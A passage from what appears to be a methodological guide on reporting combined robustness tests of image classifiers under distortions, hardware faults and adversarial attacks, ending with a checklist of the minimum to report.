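The most complete option is to report the result for every configuration. *RoBIC* notes that, for a single threat, a score at one distortion is only one point on a curve. A tester can print the results for two threats as a grid, but with four or more, nobody can read all the results at once. The tester should then publish them as a data file and summarise them with the average, the worst configuration and the share of configurations below a required accuracy. If the required accuracy is 80%, P fails in one of 16 configurations and Q in none.

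### The minimum to report

A combined test should report at least the following:

- The domains it covers, every threat's levels in physical units, and how the tester matched them.
- Accuracy with no threat, with each threat alone and in every combined configuration, with the number of inputs and the margins of error.
- The sequence in which the threats act, and whether they act on the same inference.
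- The type and duration of the faults, the level at which the tester injected them, the number of fault maps and the spread between maps.
- What the adversary knows about the faults and conditions, whether the tester recomputed the attack for each configuration, and the results of the gradient checks.
- Human accuracy on a sample from the harshest image conditions.
- The worst configuration alongside any average, and the source of any frequency weights.
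- The code, software versions, random seeds and input-by-input results, so that others can recalculate the interactions on a different scale.
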